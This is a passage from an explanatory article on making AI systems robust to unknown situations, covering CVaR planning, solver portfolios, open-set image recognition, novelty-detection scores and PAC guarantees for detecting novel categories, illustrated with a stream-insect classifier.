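where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ, ‖h‖ measures the complexity of the model, and λ sets the price of complexity. At λ = 0 the procedure fits the training data as closely as it can, and as λ grows it produces simpler and simpler models. Dietterich cites a 2009 proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor for the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. For this classifier, adding the penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary who can move the training examples by a total distance of λ. So λ, which had looked like an arbitrary setting,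 is the adversary's budget.

### Conditional value at risk

Planners usually aim for the best average outcome. Dietterich pointed out that a conservation policy could have a good average even though the species goes extinct 25% of the time. Another objective, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average of only the worst outcomes. With its parameter α set to 0.1, it averages the worst 10% of all outcomes.

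He illustrated it with a policy whose worst 10% of outcomes averaged 3.06. Searching for the policy with the highest CVaR raised this average by 29%, to 3.94, but made very good outcomes significantly less common.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that this kind of caution also protects against errors in the model. To see why, suppose that a policy has three possible outcomes, and that an adversary can multiply the probability of each by anything from 0 to 10, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

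| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 7.4 |
| Adversary's multiplier | 10 | 10 | 0 | |
| Probability after the change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 |

The adversary does the most damage by putting all the probability on the two bad outcomes, which lowers the average to 2. The worst 10% of outcomes in the original model are the same two in equal parts, so their average is also 2. A policy that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore the best defence against an adversary with a budget of 10. In general, a CVaR level of α corresponds to a budget of η = 1/α.

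Most plans have several steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to a new state with some probability. The adversary can multiply these transition probabilities, but the product of the multipliers along any path can be at most η. If η is 10 and the adversary has made one transition five times as likely, it can at most double the probability of a later one on the same path. Chow and colleagues consider this more realistic than assuming that the worst happens at every step. Their planning algorithm tracks how much of the adversary's budget remains, so the agent can become more or less cautious as events unfold.

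Later work refined the method. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an example in which two actions both achieve the best possible CVaR, but one has a better average. Chow and colleagues' algorithm would choose the action with the worse average, which lowers average performance without improving CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) extends the approach to cases where the range of possible errors depends on the agent's decisions.

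The adversary can only multiply probabilities already in the model, so however large its budget, it can't introduce an event that the model gives zero probability or has no state for. If a driverless car's model includes skids, CVaR protects the car against the possibility that they are ten times as common as its designers thought, but it doesn't protect against events the designers left out of the model.

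### Robust inference

The last idea for known unknowns is to represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A hierarchical model assigns probabilities to their possible values. A credal network replaces a single number with a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4 for the prior probability of a disease. If one treatment is best across the whole range, a doctor can prescribe it without a more exact figure. Exact calculation takes too long for most credal networks, but there are efficient methods for some restricted kinds.

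Adnan Darwiche and his collaborators applied similar reasoning to the choice of medical tests. Their rule is to order the test most likely to lead to a diagnosis that further tests would not change, rather than the test with the highest expected value of information, which is the standard choice. But this stability holds only among the diseases on the program's list. If the patient has an unlisted disease, it may make a wrong diagnosis look more trustworthy than it is.

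### Noticing that the model has failed

Dietterich's first idea for unknown unknowns was to detect that a model is failing before it causes a serious error. For a single input, this can mean calculating an anomaly score. He said his group's own experiments with insects and letters left "a lot of room for improvement".

The task is easier if the system can wait for more inputs. In change-point detection, it compares its most recent k inputs with the k before them and raises an alarm if the two sets differ too much. A larger k gives the comparison more data but delays the alarm. If the change involves no new classes, the system may then be able to adapt using methods for covariate shift.

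Dietterich's slides list other warning signs. A classifier that reads English text should find each letter about as often as it usually appears in English. If it doesn't, either the text has changed or the classifier has failed. An agent's estimate of its prospects should rise as it approaches its goal, so a sudden fall may indicate a new obstacle. ALVINN, an early neural network for steering a vehicle, used the same internal layer to steer and to reproduce the camera image. If it reproduced the image badly, that layer had probably not captured the scene, so the steering was suspect too.

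### Causal models

Dietterich recommended causal models, which represent what produces what, because they carry over better to new situations and can be easier to learn. A statistical model may record only what tends to occur together, such as a falling barometer and rain. A program relying on that pattern will forecast rain whenever someone carries the barometer up a hill. It could account for the climb if it had a causal model in which both weather and altitude affect the reading.

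He added that this works only if the causal variables are the same in the new situation. A causal model that left out altitude would make the same mistake on the hill as the statistical one. Causal models therefore help most when familiar causes combine in new ways, and they offer little protection against a cause that nobody included.

### Several ways to do a thing

Minsky had contrasted computer programs, which almost any error can paralyse, with people, who "usually know several different ways to do something". Dietterich drew on this to recommend portfolios, which are collections of different methods for the same task. His main evidence was SATzilla, a program for satisfiability problems, which involve finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. For example, (a or b) and (not a or c) is true if a and c are true, whatever b is. Real problems can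 have hundreds of thousands of bracketed conditions like these, and a solver that is fast on one problem can be far too slow on another.

SATzilla attacks each instance in stages:

- It runs a solver called March_dl04 for five seconds, which is enough for 40–45% of the instances.
- It runs a different kind of solver, SAPS, for two seconds, which solves another 5–14%.
- If neither succeeds, it computes 48 features of the instance, such as the ratio of conditions to variables.
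- A learned classifier uses these features to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time.

The test set had 1,490 instances, each with a time limit of 1,200 seconds. March_dl04, the best single solver, solved 80% of them, and SATzilla solved 92%, a difference of nearly 180 instances. A hypothetical selector that picked the best solver for each instance would have solved them all. SATzilla's 8% shortfall must come from imperfect choices and the time spent making them.

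Its selector is a learned model with its own weaknesses. *SATzilla* (2011) reports that one later version performed "quite poorly" on this category of problems, probably because of a weakness in the feature-based classifier.

The portfolio is safe because it can check its answers. When a solver proposes values for the variables, the program can put them into the formula and check whether the formula is true. If it isn't, another solver can take over. Dietterich called this a powerful kind of knowledge that combinations of learned classifiers lack. Five insect classifiers trained on the same 54 groups will each return an insect name for a twig. Disagreement among them would be a useful warning, but no calculation on the names will show that all five are wrong.

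SATzilla is also an odd example of robustness to unknown unknowns. Every instance is a formula of the same form. The only uncertainty is which of seven listed solvers will be fastest, and that is a known unknown. Dietterich noted that the program does not explicitly represent or reason about this uncertainty, but its builders certainly knew about it. The results show that a variety of methods helps when something can verify their answers, but not that it helps in a world with new kinds of things in it.

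Horvitz also came to recommend portfolios. *AI, People, and the Open World with Eric Horvitz*, ACM's announcement of a later talk, lists them among the ways to make systems more robust, along with practicing in simulated environments and transferring learning from one task to another.

Dietterich wanted to extend the idea from methods to knowledge, following Minsky's remark that "you don't really understand something if you only understand it one way". A toy arch can be described by its structure, as two upright blocks with a third across the top, or by its function, as something that forces a child to change hands when pushing a toy car through. A system with both descriptions could recognise an oddly shaped arch that fits only one of them.

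The AI of the time was far from this. One program correctly captioned a photograph "a black and white cat is sitting on a chair", but it used the word "sitting" because captions that mention cats and chairs often contain it. It had no information about the cat's owner, who would want the chair back, so it could not predict that the cat would soon be somewhere else.

### Expanding the model

The final idea was to give systems more knowledge. Dietterich said that nobody can build a model of everything, but existing systems "have a model of almost nothing". He mentioned Cyc, programs that extract facts from the web, and the large collections of linked facts behind search engines.

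This recommendation is in tension with his earlier formula, under which a more complex model needs more data. He acknowledged part of the difficulty, noting that every addition may contain an error and inference can spread it, so an expanded model may end up less accurate than the original. He proposed constant testing, which works well for search engines because millions of queries a day expose the mistakes. A surgical robot offers far fewer chances to find mistakes without harming patients.

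Of his four ideas for unknown unknowns, only detection responds to something that the model still omits. It works only if the omission leaves some trace in the data, as a twig does in a photograph but an unreported potato does not. Expansion turns unknown unknowns into known ones, but someone has to do this before the system needs the knowledge. A portfolio of methods may happen to include one that does not rely on the missing piece, but the system still has to recognise that this method has the right answer.

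### Marcus's rival agenda

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the main remedy lay in how systems represent the world. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) defined robust AI as intelligence that can apply what it knows to a wide range of problems as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult. He contrasted this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which succeeds in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. One example was a vision system that generally recognised school buses but not one lying on its side on a snowy road.

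His simplest demonstration used binary numbers. In every example used to train a basic neural network, the output was the same as the input: 0010 gave 0010, and 1010 gave 1010. A person sees at once that the rule is to copy the number. But every training example was even, so its last digit was always 0. Given 1111, the network typically returned 1110. It copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, and adding more layers did not help.

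A line of ordinary computer code that copies x works for every x, because the programmer wrote it in terms of a variable. Marcus concluded that robust AI needs such operations over variables, and he set out four steps:

1. Build hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the manipulation of symbols.
2. Give them large stores of knowledge, including abstract and causal knowledge.
3. Develop ways to reason with that knowledge.
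4. Have the systems build and update internal models of the people, objects and events around them.

Marcus discovered Dietterich's address only after finishing an earlier book on the subject. He called it excellent but classed its eight suggestions as "engineering practice", along with long-established techniques such as redundancy and safety tolerances. Both agendas include causal models and large stores of knowledge, but Marcus focused on giving systems a much better model of the world. Dietterich assumed that even the best model would have gaps and focused on what a system should do about them.

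Operations over variables help with new instances of a familiar relationship. Marcus's example is the rule that if someone breaks a bottle containing a liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. The rule applies to bottles of any size and colour, whatever liquid they contain. But these operations don't supply a relationship that is missing from the system's knowledge. Marcus accepted that internal models can be incomplete or inaccurate, but none of his four steps is a way to notice when they are.

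Some of Marcus's evidence is also out of date. He quoted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which completed a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's by placing them "at my mom's house". Given a problem in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, it put the total at seventeen. Later language models handle such questions easily, largely because their builders trained bigger networks on more text, a strategy that Marcus had compared to waiting for a miracle.

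Another of his objections has held up better. He wrote that advocates of learning from data with ever more computing power drew their successes from closed-ended domains such as games and object classification, whereas common sense is open-ended. The same objection applies to SATzilla, and to Chow and colleagues' proof that caution and robustness are equivalent, since the proof assumes a finite list of states.

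## How can a classifier notice a class it has never seen?

Dietterich used his group's stream-insect classifier to illustrate the detection of model failures. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys the country's freshwater streams every year. Field workers catch specimens in nets, and laboratory staff identify each insect to at least genus, which is slow and requires considerable expertise. The classifier identified insects well in test photographs from its 54 groups, but real samples also contain much that belongs to none of them.

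### Stream insects and letters

The team had used discriminative training, in which a program learns only what separates the 54 insect groups from one another. In generative training, it instead learns what each group looks like, so in principle it can detect that an image resembles none of them. Dietterich notes that discriminative training usually gives better accuracy on the known classes, but it also forces the classifier to label a twig as an insect.

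The simplest remedy is to abstain when the classifier's confidence is low. For the insect classifier, this rule had an equal error rate of more than 20%, meaning that at the threshold where the false alarm rate and the miss rate match, both were above 20%. In a sample of 900 known-class and 100 novel-class items, the rule would reject more than 180 known-class items and assign known classes to more than 20 novel ones. Dietterich considered this unacceptable.

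His group then tried putting a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier, so that the classifier labeled only the inputs the detector let through. The researchers tested the detector on a public collection of capital letters, each described by 16 measurements such as its width and height. They trained it on As and Bs, then measured how well it flagged the letters C to Z.

The detector was an isolation forest, a method that exploits the fact that unusual items are easy to separate from the rest:

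1. Take a random sample of the training examples.
2. Choose one measurement at random, and a random cut-off between its smallest and largest values in the sample. Split the examples at the cut-off.
3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until every example is alone or the splitting reaches a set limit. The result is a tree.
4. Repeat with new random samples to build many trees.
5. Pass a new item down every tree and count the splits it goes through. The fewer it needs on average, the higher its anomaly score.

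Suppose a sample contains 99 letters with widths between 0 and 1, and one with a width of 10. A random cut-off between 0 and 10 falls in the gap above 1 nine times out of ten, so a single split on width usually isolates the wide letter, while the others need many more splits. The usual score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the item and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. An ordinary item scores about 0.5, and an item that the trees isolate almost at once scores close to 1.

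The isolation forest did better than a rule based on the classifier's confidence. But to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. At those rates, a laboratory would still have to check half of its known insects by hand.

### Open-space risk

Treating low confidence as a sign of an unknown class works only if confidence falls as inputs become less like the training data, and with many classifiers it does not. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formally described this problem in 2013 in terms of open-space risk. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes this as the risk of labeling data that is far from any known training example.

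Linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight boundary, show why this matters. Suppose one separates mayflies from smaller insects by length alone. The mayflies it was trained on were between 10 and 20 mm long, and it labels anything over 10 mm a mayfly, including a branch one metre long. Because a linear classifier's score rises with distance from the boundary, the branch even gets a higher score than any real mayfly. With more measurements, the boundary becomes a line or a plane, but the classifier still assigns everything on one side of it to the same class, however far away it is.

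Scheirer and colleagues measured the risk as the share of the region assigned to a class that lies away from the training examples. If we count lengths up to 1,010 mm, the mayfly class covers 1,000 mm, of which 990 mm contains no training data, so the risk is 99%. With an upper limit of 25 mm, the class would cover only 15 mm, of which 5 mm is empty, and the risk would fall to a third. Their training procedure minimised a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data.

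Their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, added a second boundary parallel to the first, much like the upper limit on length. But with two or more measurements, the space between the parallel boundaries still extends sideways without end. The definition also doesn't specify how to measure distance or in what space. Distance between pixel values is a poor guide, because two photographs of the same insect can differ in almost every pixel.

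Another paper from 2015, *Towards Open World Recognition* by Bendale and Boult, also covers what to do with an item after rejecting it. The system detects unknown items, people label them, and the system adds the new classes step by step. The method represents each class by the average of its examples and rejects an item that is too far from every average. A laboratory could then add a class for twigs by averaging labeled photographs of twigs, without retraining the whole system.

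### Scores from a neural network

A neural network's last layer gives each class a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zⱼ is the logit of class j, and the sum runs over all the classes. The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016 as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If it falls below a threshold, the system raises an alarm. Another option is to skip the softmax step and apply the threshold to the maximum logit. The following three images show how the two scores differ:

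| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, −1, −2 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 3.9, 0 | 0.52 | 4 |

Every logit of image 2 is 2 lower than the matching logit of image 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images have a top probability of about 0.94. A threshold of 3 on the maximum logit would flag image 2 and accept image 1. Such a threshold is useful because networks tend to produce smaller logits for images unlike their training data. But the maximum logit does not reflect the near tie in image 3, where the network could easily have mistaken one known class for another.

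Bendale and Boult thought that a threshold on probability was the wrong tool because it amounts to "rejecting uncertain predictions, rather than rejecting unknown classes". They pointed to fooling images, which researchers generate by computer to score highly for some class, though people see no resemblance to it. A network may label one a baseball with near certainty.

Their alternative, OpenMax, uses the whole pattern of logits. A photograph of a hammerhead shark gives a high logit for hammerheads, but also fairly high ones for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for birds and baseballs. A fooling image may match the hammerhead logit without matching the rest. OpenMax works as follows:

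1. For each class, average the logits of all the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives the class's typical pattern.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a curve to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiments). The curve gives the probability that an image at a given distance is an outlier.
3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits and reduce each logit according to its outlier probability, with smaller corrections for lower-ranked classes.
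4. Add up the amounts removed and make the total the logit of an extra "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the top probability is below a threshold.

To simplify, suppose that OpenMax corrects only the top class of image 1 and finds a 75% probability that the image is an outlier. It reduces the top logit from 4 to 1 and moves the remaining 3 points to "unknown". The logits are now 3 for "unknown" and 1, 1 and 0 for the known classes, so "unknown" gets a probability of about 0.76 and the system rejects the image.

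Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. The test set had 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, an improvement of 4.3 percentage points. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images.

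"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk. But the proof measures distance between patterns of logits, so it doesn't cover a new class that produces a familiar pattern. The failures the paper reported were of this kind. It predicted that OpenMax would accept an unlisted species of shark, because the logits may be nearly the same as those of a listed one. For the insect classifier, an unlisted stonefly would probably be much harder to reject than a twig.

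### Accuracy and novelty detection

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at noticing new ones. Many researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that a very accurate classifier would have fitted its training data too closely. The team trained networks on some of the classes in standard collections and held back the others. For example, they trained on six digits and tested on the remaining four. They compared the maximum softmax probability with two versions of a more elaborate method. Across methods and collections, accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC, a measure of how well a method separates known classes from new ones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

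On ImageNet, the relationship between a network's accuracy and its ability to detect new classes was weaker across many types of network. The correlation was 0.88 when the new classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they were more distinct. Within a single family of networks, it rose to 0.99 or more. The vision transformer, a newer design, detected new classes better than its accuracy predicted, but its builders had first trained it on a larger collection that included some of those classes.

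Vaze and colleagues then improved the simple baseline by training the classifier for longer, varying the training images more and switching to the maximum logit as the score. This gave the best published results on four of six standard tests. When they made similar improvements to the leading specialised method, it did hardly any better than the improved baseline, so part of the field's apparent progress may have come from comparisons with poorly trained baselines. They concluded that novelty detection could benefit directly from advances in ordinary image recognition.

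A correlation across classifiers doesn't show how well any one of them detects new classes. An accurate classifier may rank novel items better than a weak one but still miss many of them at a practical threshold. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the classifier labels the accepted items correctly.

### Large-scale comparisons

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on three tasks built from ImageNet. In the easiest task for novelty detection, the known classes were dog breeds and the new ones included devices, vehicles and food. In the hardest, the known and new classes came from the same broad groups. The table gives results for a network with ordinary training. "Correct" is the share of known-class images that the system accepts and labels correctly when it mistakes 10% of new-class images for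 known ones.

| Score | Distant new classes: AUROC | Distant: correct | Similar new classes: AUROC | Similar: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.1% | 55.0% | 80.1% | 54.0% |
| OpenMax | 92.0% | 61.6% | 81.0% | 54.6% |
| Maximum logit | 96.9% | 65.6% | 83.6% | 51.9% |

OpenMax and the maximum logit were clearly better when the new classes were distant from the known ones. When they were similar, the maximum logit had the highest AUROC but the lowest share of correct labels at that threshold. Bisgin and colleagues concluded that no method offered a reasonable improvement over softmax when the known and new classes were alike.

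They also trained networks on images from outside the known classes, teaching them to spread their probability evenly over the known classes for such images. On the hardest task, with softmax scores, this raised the AUROC from 74% to 91% for new images from the outside classes used in training, but only from 80% to 83% for classes absent from training.

*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) examines how novelty detection affects individual classes. A system normally applies one threshold to all classes. If a class is hard to recognise, even its correctly labeled images may have low scores, so a stricter threshold removes them first. In the stream survey, a hard-to-identify mayfly could largely disappear from the accepted results, and a biologist might mistake this for a decline in its population.

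The GHOST method compares each image with training images of the class the network has assigned it to. For each class, it records the mean and standard deviation (the typical spread) of every feature that the network computes just before the logits, using only correctly classified training images. For a new image, it calculates how many standard deviations each feature lies from the predicted class's mean, adds these up, and divides the class's logit by the total. In a network with 1,280 features, a typical image might have a total deviation of about 1,000. With a logit of 12, its score would be 0.012. A less typical image with the same logit and a total of 2,000 would score 0.006.

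The next table shows results for one large network on 1,000 new classes chosen to resemble the known ones. Variation is the standard deviation of the per-class correct rates divided by their mean, at a threshold that misses 10% of novel items. NNGuide, which compares each image with stored training images, led a public ranking of novelty-detection methods at the time.

| Score | AUROC | Miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate | Variation between classes |
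|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 81% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 75% | 75% | 0.60 |
| Maximum logit | 71% | 74% | 0.61 |
| NNGuide | 52% | 89% | 2.28 |

GHOST was best on every measure but missed 62% of the novel items. On an easier collection, it missed 26%. The other methods' results depended heavily on the network and the test. The maximum softmax probability beat the maximum logit in AUROC on all four collections with both main networks, although Vaze and colleagues had recommended the maximum logit. NNGuide did little better than chance here despite its place in the ranking.

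GHOST did poorly on DenseNet-121, an older, less accurate network whose features more often departed from the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes. With one of the main networks, the maximum softmax probability did slightly better than GHOST on photographs of places. GHOST's developers, Rabinowitz and colleagues, ran the comparison themselves. One of them, Terrance Boult, had also co-written the OpenMax paper, and they acknowledge that OpenMax is less effective at large scale than some simple baselines.

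### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

Guerin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that much of this research has the wrong target. They say that runtime monitors, which check a model's predictions during use and discard unsafe ones, should catch wrong answers whatever their cause, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. Their experiments showed that very good results at detecting unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the monitor that catches errors best.

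Even a perfect novelty detector can miss many of a classifier's errors. Suppose that the insect classifier correctly names 90% of the 900 known insects in a sample that also contains 100 novel items. It makes 90 mistakes on the known insects and 100 on the novel items. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the mistakes on the novel items, which are 53% of the total. If the sample contained 10 novel items instead of 100, it would catch 10%.

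*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, points out that classifiers usually get some of their own training images wrong. A monitor should catch these errors too. A classifier may also be right about an unfamiliar input, such as a mayfly photographed under a new lamp, and an alarm would then throw away a correct answer.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. They imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. It might encounter a kind of ape missing from its training data, a meerkat, or a photograph of a house number. People could disagree about whether the new ape is an outlier, but whether the classifier labels it correctly is a matter of fact.

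They tested a range of confidence scores on data that included wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. To compare the scores, they ranked each classifier's answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate among the answers above every possible cut-off, and averaged those rates. For example, if four answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is about 15%. A lower average is better. A more accurate classifier also lowers the average, so a confidence score can't get a good result merely because its classifier makes many obvious mistakes.

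None of the newer methods beat softmax-based scores across the whole range of tests. On wildlife photographs like those in training, the average error was 6.2% with the maximum softmax probability and 9.0% with the maximum logit. The maximum logit did better when the new images were very different from the training data, and in one such test its error was 27.0%, compared with 32.1% for softmax. This fits the earlier example of image 3, since a near tie between two known classes lowers the maximum softmax probability but not the maximum logit.

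Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding puts softmax at a disadvantage. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with limited precision, so many values just below 1 become exactly 1 and the system can no longer rank them. With greater precision, one network's AUROC for separating its wrong answers from its right ones rose from about 86% to 95%. Softmax may therefore perform better than some published comparisons suggest.

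Novelty detection matters even when the goal is to catch errors, because every label the classifier can give to a member of a new class is wrong. A complete error detector would therefore have to detect new classes too. Jaeger and colleagues found that the scores that did best on new classes very different from the known ones came from novelty research, which supports testing this ability separately. When they tested new classes, they left out the known-class images that the classifier had got wrong, so that those errors would not obscure the result.

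The criticism is also weaker against a careful definition of novelty. Yang and colleagues say the application should determine which distribution counts as familiar. They also offer an alternative definition, under which a detector should flag inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". If the builders expect the insect classifier to work under different lamps, a new lamp should not trigger an alarm. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) takes a similar middle position, defining what to detect in relation to the deployed model and including both new classes and changed conditions.

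Distinguishing misclassifications from unknown classes also matters because they call for different responses to an alarm. A misidentified mayfly needs the correct name from the existing list, while an unlisted species needs a new class and may be the most interesting find in the sample. A monitor that signals only that an error is likely cannot make this distinction, which open-world recognition requires.

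Guerin and colleagues are right about how to test a monitor meant to prevent mistakes, because counting only novel items leaves out errors on familiar ones, which may be far more common. But if new classes are rare in the test data, a single error count can hide a failure to catch them, so it is better to measure both overall errors and performance on new classes.

Research on landing aircraft by camera now treats detecting novel inputs and detecting model errors as separate tasks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes novelty detection as at best a rough proxy for error detection and recommends defining it more narrowly to keep the two distinct. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes that a monitor also check the network's internal features and discard an estimate if the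 features the network usually relies on are absent, even when the image looks normal and the estimate is confident.

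## Can the share of missed novelties be guaranteed?

A laboratory can set an anomaly detector's false alarm rate using only items from known classes. For example, it can score 1,000 insects from its 54 groups and place the threshold just below the 50 highest scores. About 5% of future specimens from those groups will then raise an alarm. The miss rate is harder to control because it depends on the scores of novel-class items, and the laboratory has no labeled examples of those. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier algorithm that guaranteed a detection rate under general conditions.

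### Limiting false alarms

Conformal p-values turn the laboratory's rough 5% into a limit that holds for any anomaly detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied them in detail. The method needs a calibration set, which consists of known-class items that the detector did not train on. For each new item, the system counts the calibration items with an anomaly score at least as high and calculates

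p = (1 + count) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set)

Suppose 19 of 999 calibration insects score at least as high as a new photograph. The p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. If the photograph comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so an alarm triggered by p-values of 0.05 or less will have a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a laboratory might have drawn. With only 99 calibration insects, one laboratory's actual rate could easily be 3% or 7%. Bates and colleagues devised more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Tests that use these p-values sometimes detect fewer novelties.

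Testing many items against one calibration set causes another problem, because an unlucky set distorts all the p-values together. Fisher's combination test, a standard way to check whether a batch contains any novelties, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues showed that if a large batch has three times as many items as the calibration set, Fisher's test gives false warnings 20.5% of the time when it is set to give them 5% of the time.

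The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates this dependence. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alarms that are false. To keep this rate below 10% among m items, the system ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.1 × rank ÷ m, and flags that item and every item ranked before it. This limit is useful when staff check every alarm by hand.

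None of these methods limits the share of novelties that a detector misses. A detector that assigned scores at random would still keep the false alarm rate at 5%, but it would miss about 95% of the twigs.

### Estimating the miss rate without labels

Liu and colleagues, including Dietterich, found a way to estimate the scores of novel-class items without labeling any. Their method uses a clean sample, which contains only known-class items, and an unlabeled mixture sample, in which a share α of the items is novel. For the stream survey, the mixture could be photographs of everything in the nets before sorting, and biologists may know roughly what α is from experience.

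For any threshold x, let F₀(x) be the share of known-class items that score x or less, and let F_a(x) and F_m(x) be the same shares for novel-class items and for the mixture. Since the mixture contains only these two kinds of item,

F_m(x) = (1 − α)F₀(x) + αF_a(x)

Rearranging gives

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α)F₀(x)) ÷ α

Items at or below the threshold raise no alarm, so F_a(x) is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is 1 − F₀(x).

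Suppose α is 0.1 and half of the clean sample scores below some threshold, so F₀ = 0.50. In a mixture of 1,000 items, 455 score below it, so F_m = 0.455. About 900 of the items belong to known classes, and half of those, 450, should be below the threshold. The remaining 5 must be novel. Since the mixture contains about 100 novel items, the miss rate is 5%. The false alarm rate is 50%, because half of the known items score above the threshold.

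The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Train an anomaly detector on the clean sample, and score every item in both samples.
2. At each score, calculate F₀ and F_m from the samples.
3. Use the formula to estimate F_a.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the estimate of F_a is no more than q, the target miss rate.

Choosing the highest such threshold keeps false alarms to a minimum.

The estimate is very sensitive to small errors, because the formula subtracts two similar numbers and divides the result by a small one. If 460 items in the mixture had scored below the threshold instead of 455, F_m would have been 0.005 higher, but the estimated miss rate would have doubled to 10%. In random samples of 1,000, this count typically varies by about 16.

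### How much data the guarantee needs

Liu and colleagues proved how large the samples must be to make such errors unlikely. If each sample has n items, and

n > ½ ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold will miss no more than q + ε of the novel items. Here ε is an allowance for estimation error, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Theorists call this form of guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

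The proof starts from the formula for F_a, which divides an error in F_m by α and multiplies an error in F₀ by (1 − α)/α. If neither error exceeds αε/(2 − α), the error in F_a can't exceed ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, both shares must be accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point at every threshold. By a known inequality, the chance of an error larger than t at any threshold is at most 2exp(−2nt²), and solving for n gives the theorem.

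The required sample grows quickly as novel items become rarer. For ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem gives these sizes:

| Share of novel items in the mixture (α) | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 |
| 0.2 | 71,000 |
| 0.1 | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 34.6 million |

If q is also 0.05, samples of this size guarantee only that the miss rate is at most 10%. To guarantee 5%, a laboratory could set q and ε to 0.025 each, but it would need four times as many items, or about 1.26 million per sample at α = 0.1. The lower q would also cause more false alarms.

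Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, extended the work and calculated how best to divide a fixed number of items between the two samples. When α is small, the best split is close to half and half. As α grows, the mixture should get a larger share, roughly 61% at α = 0.5. This calculation treats all items as equally expensive, but in practice clean items cost more because an expert has to check them.

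A laboratory also needs less data if it collects a mixture unusually rich in novel items. The resulting threshold remains valid where novel items are rarer, as long as they are of the same kinds and in the same proportions to one another.

### What the experiments found

The researchers first tested the algorithm on artificial data, where they could generate as many novel items as they needed to measure the true miss rate. Each item had nine measurements. For known-class items these varied around 0, and for novel items three or four of the nine varied around 3 instead. The target was to detect 95% of the novel items. The table shows the average detection rate over 100 runs:

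| α | 100 items per sample | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0% | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

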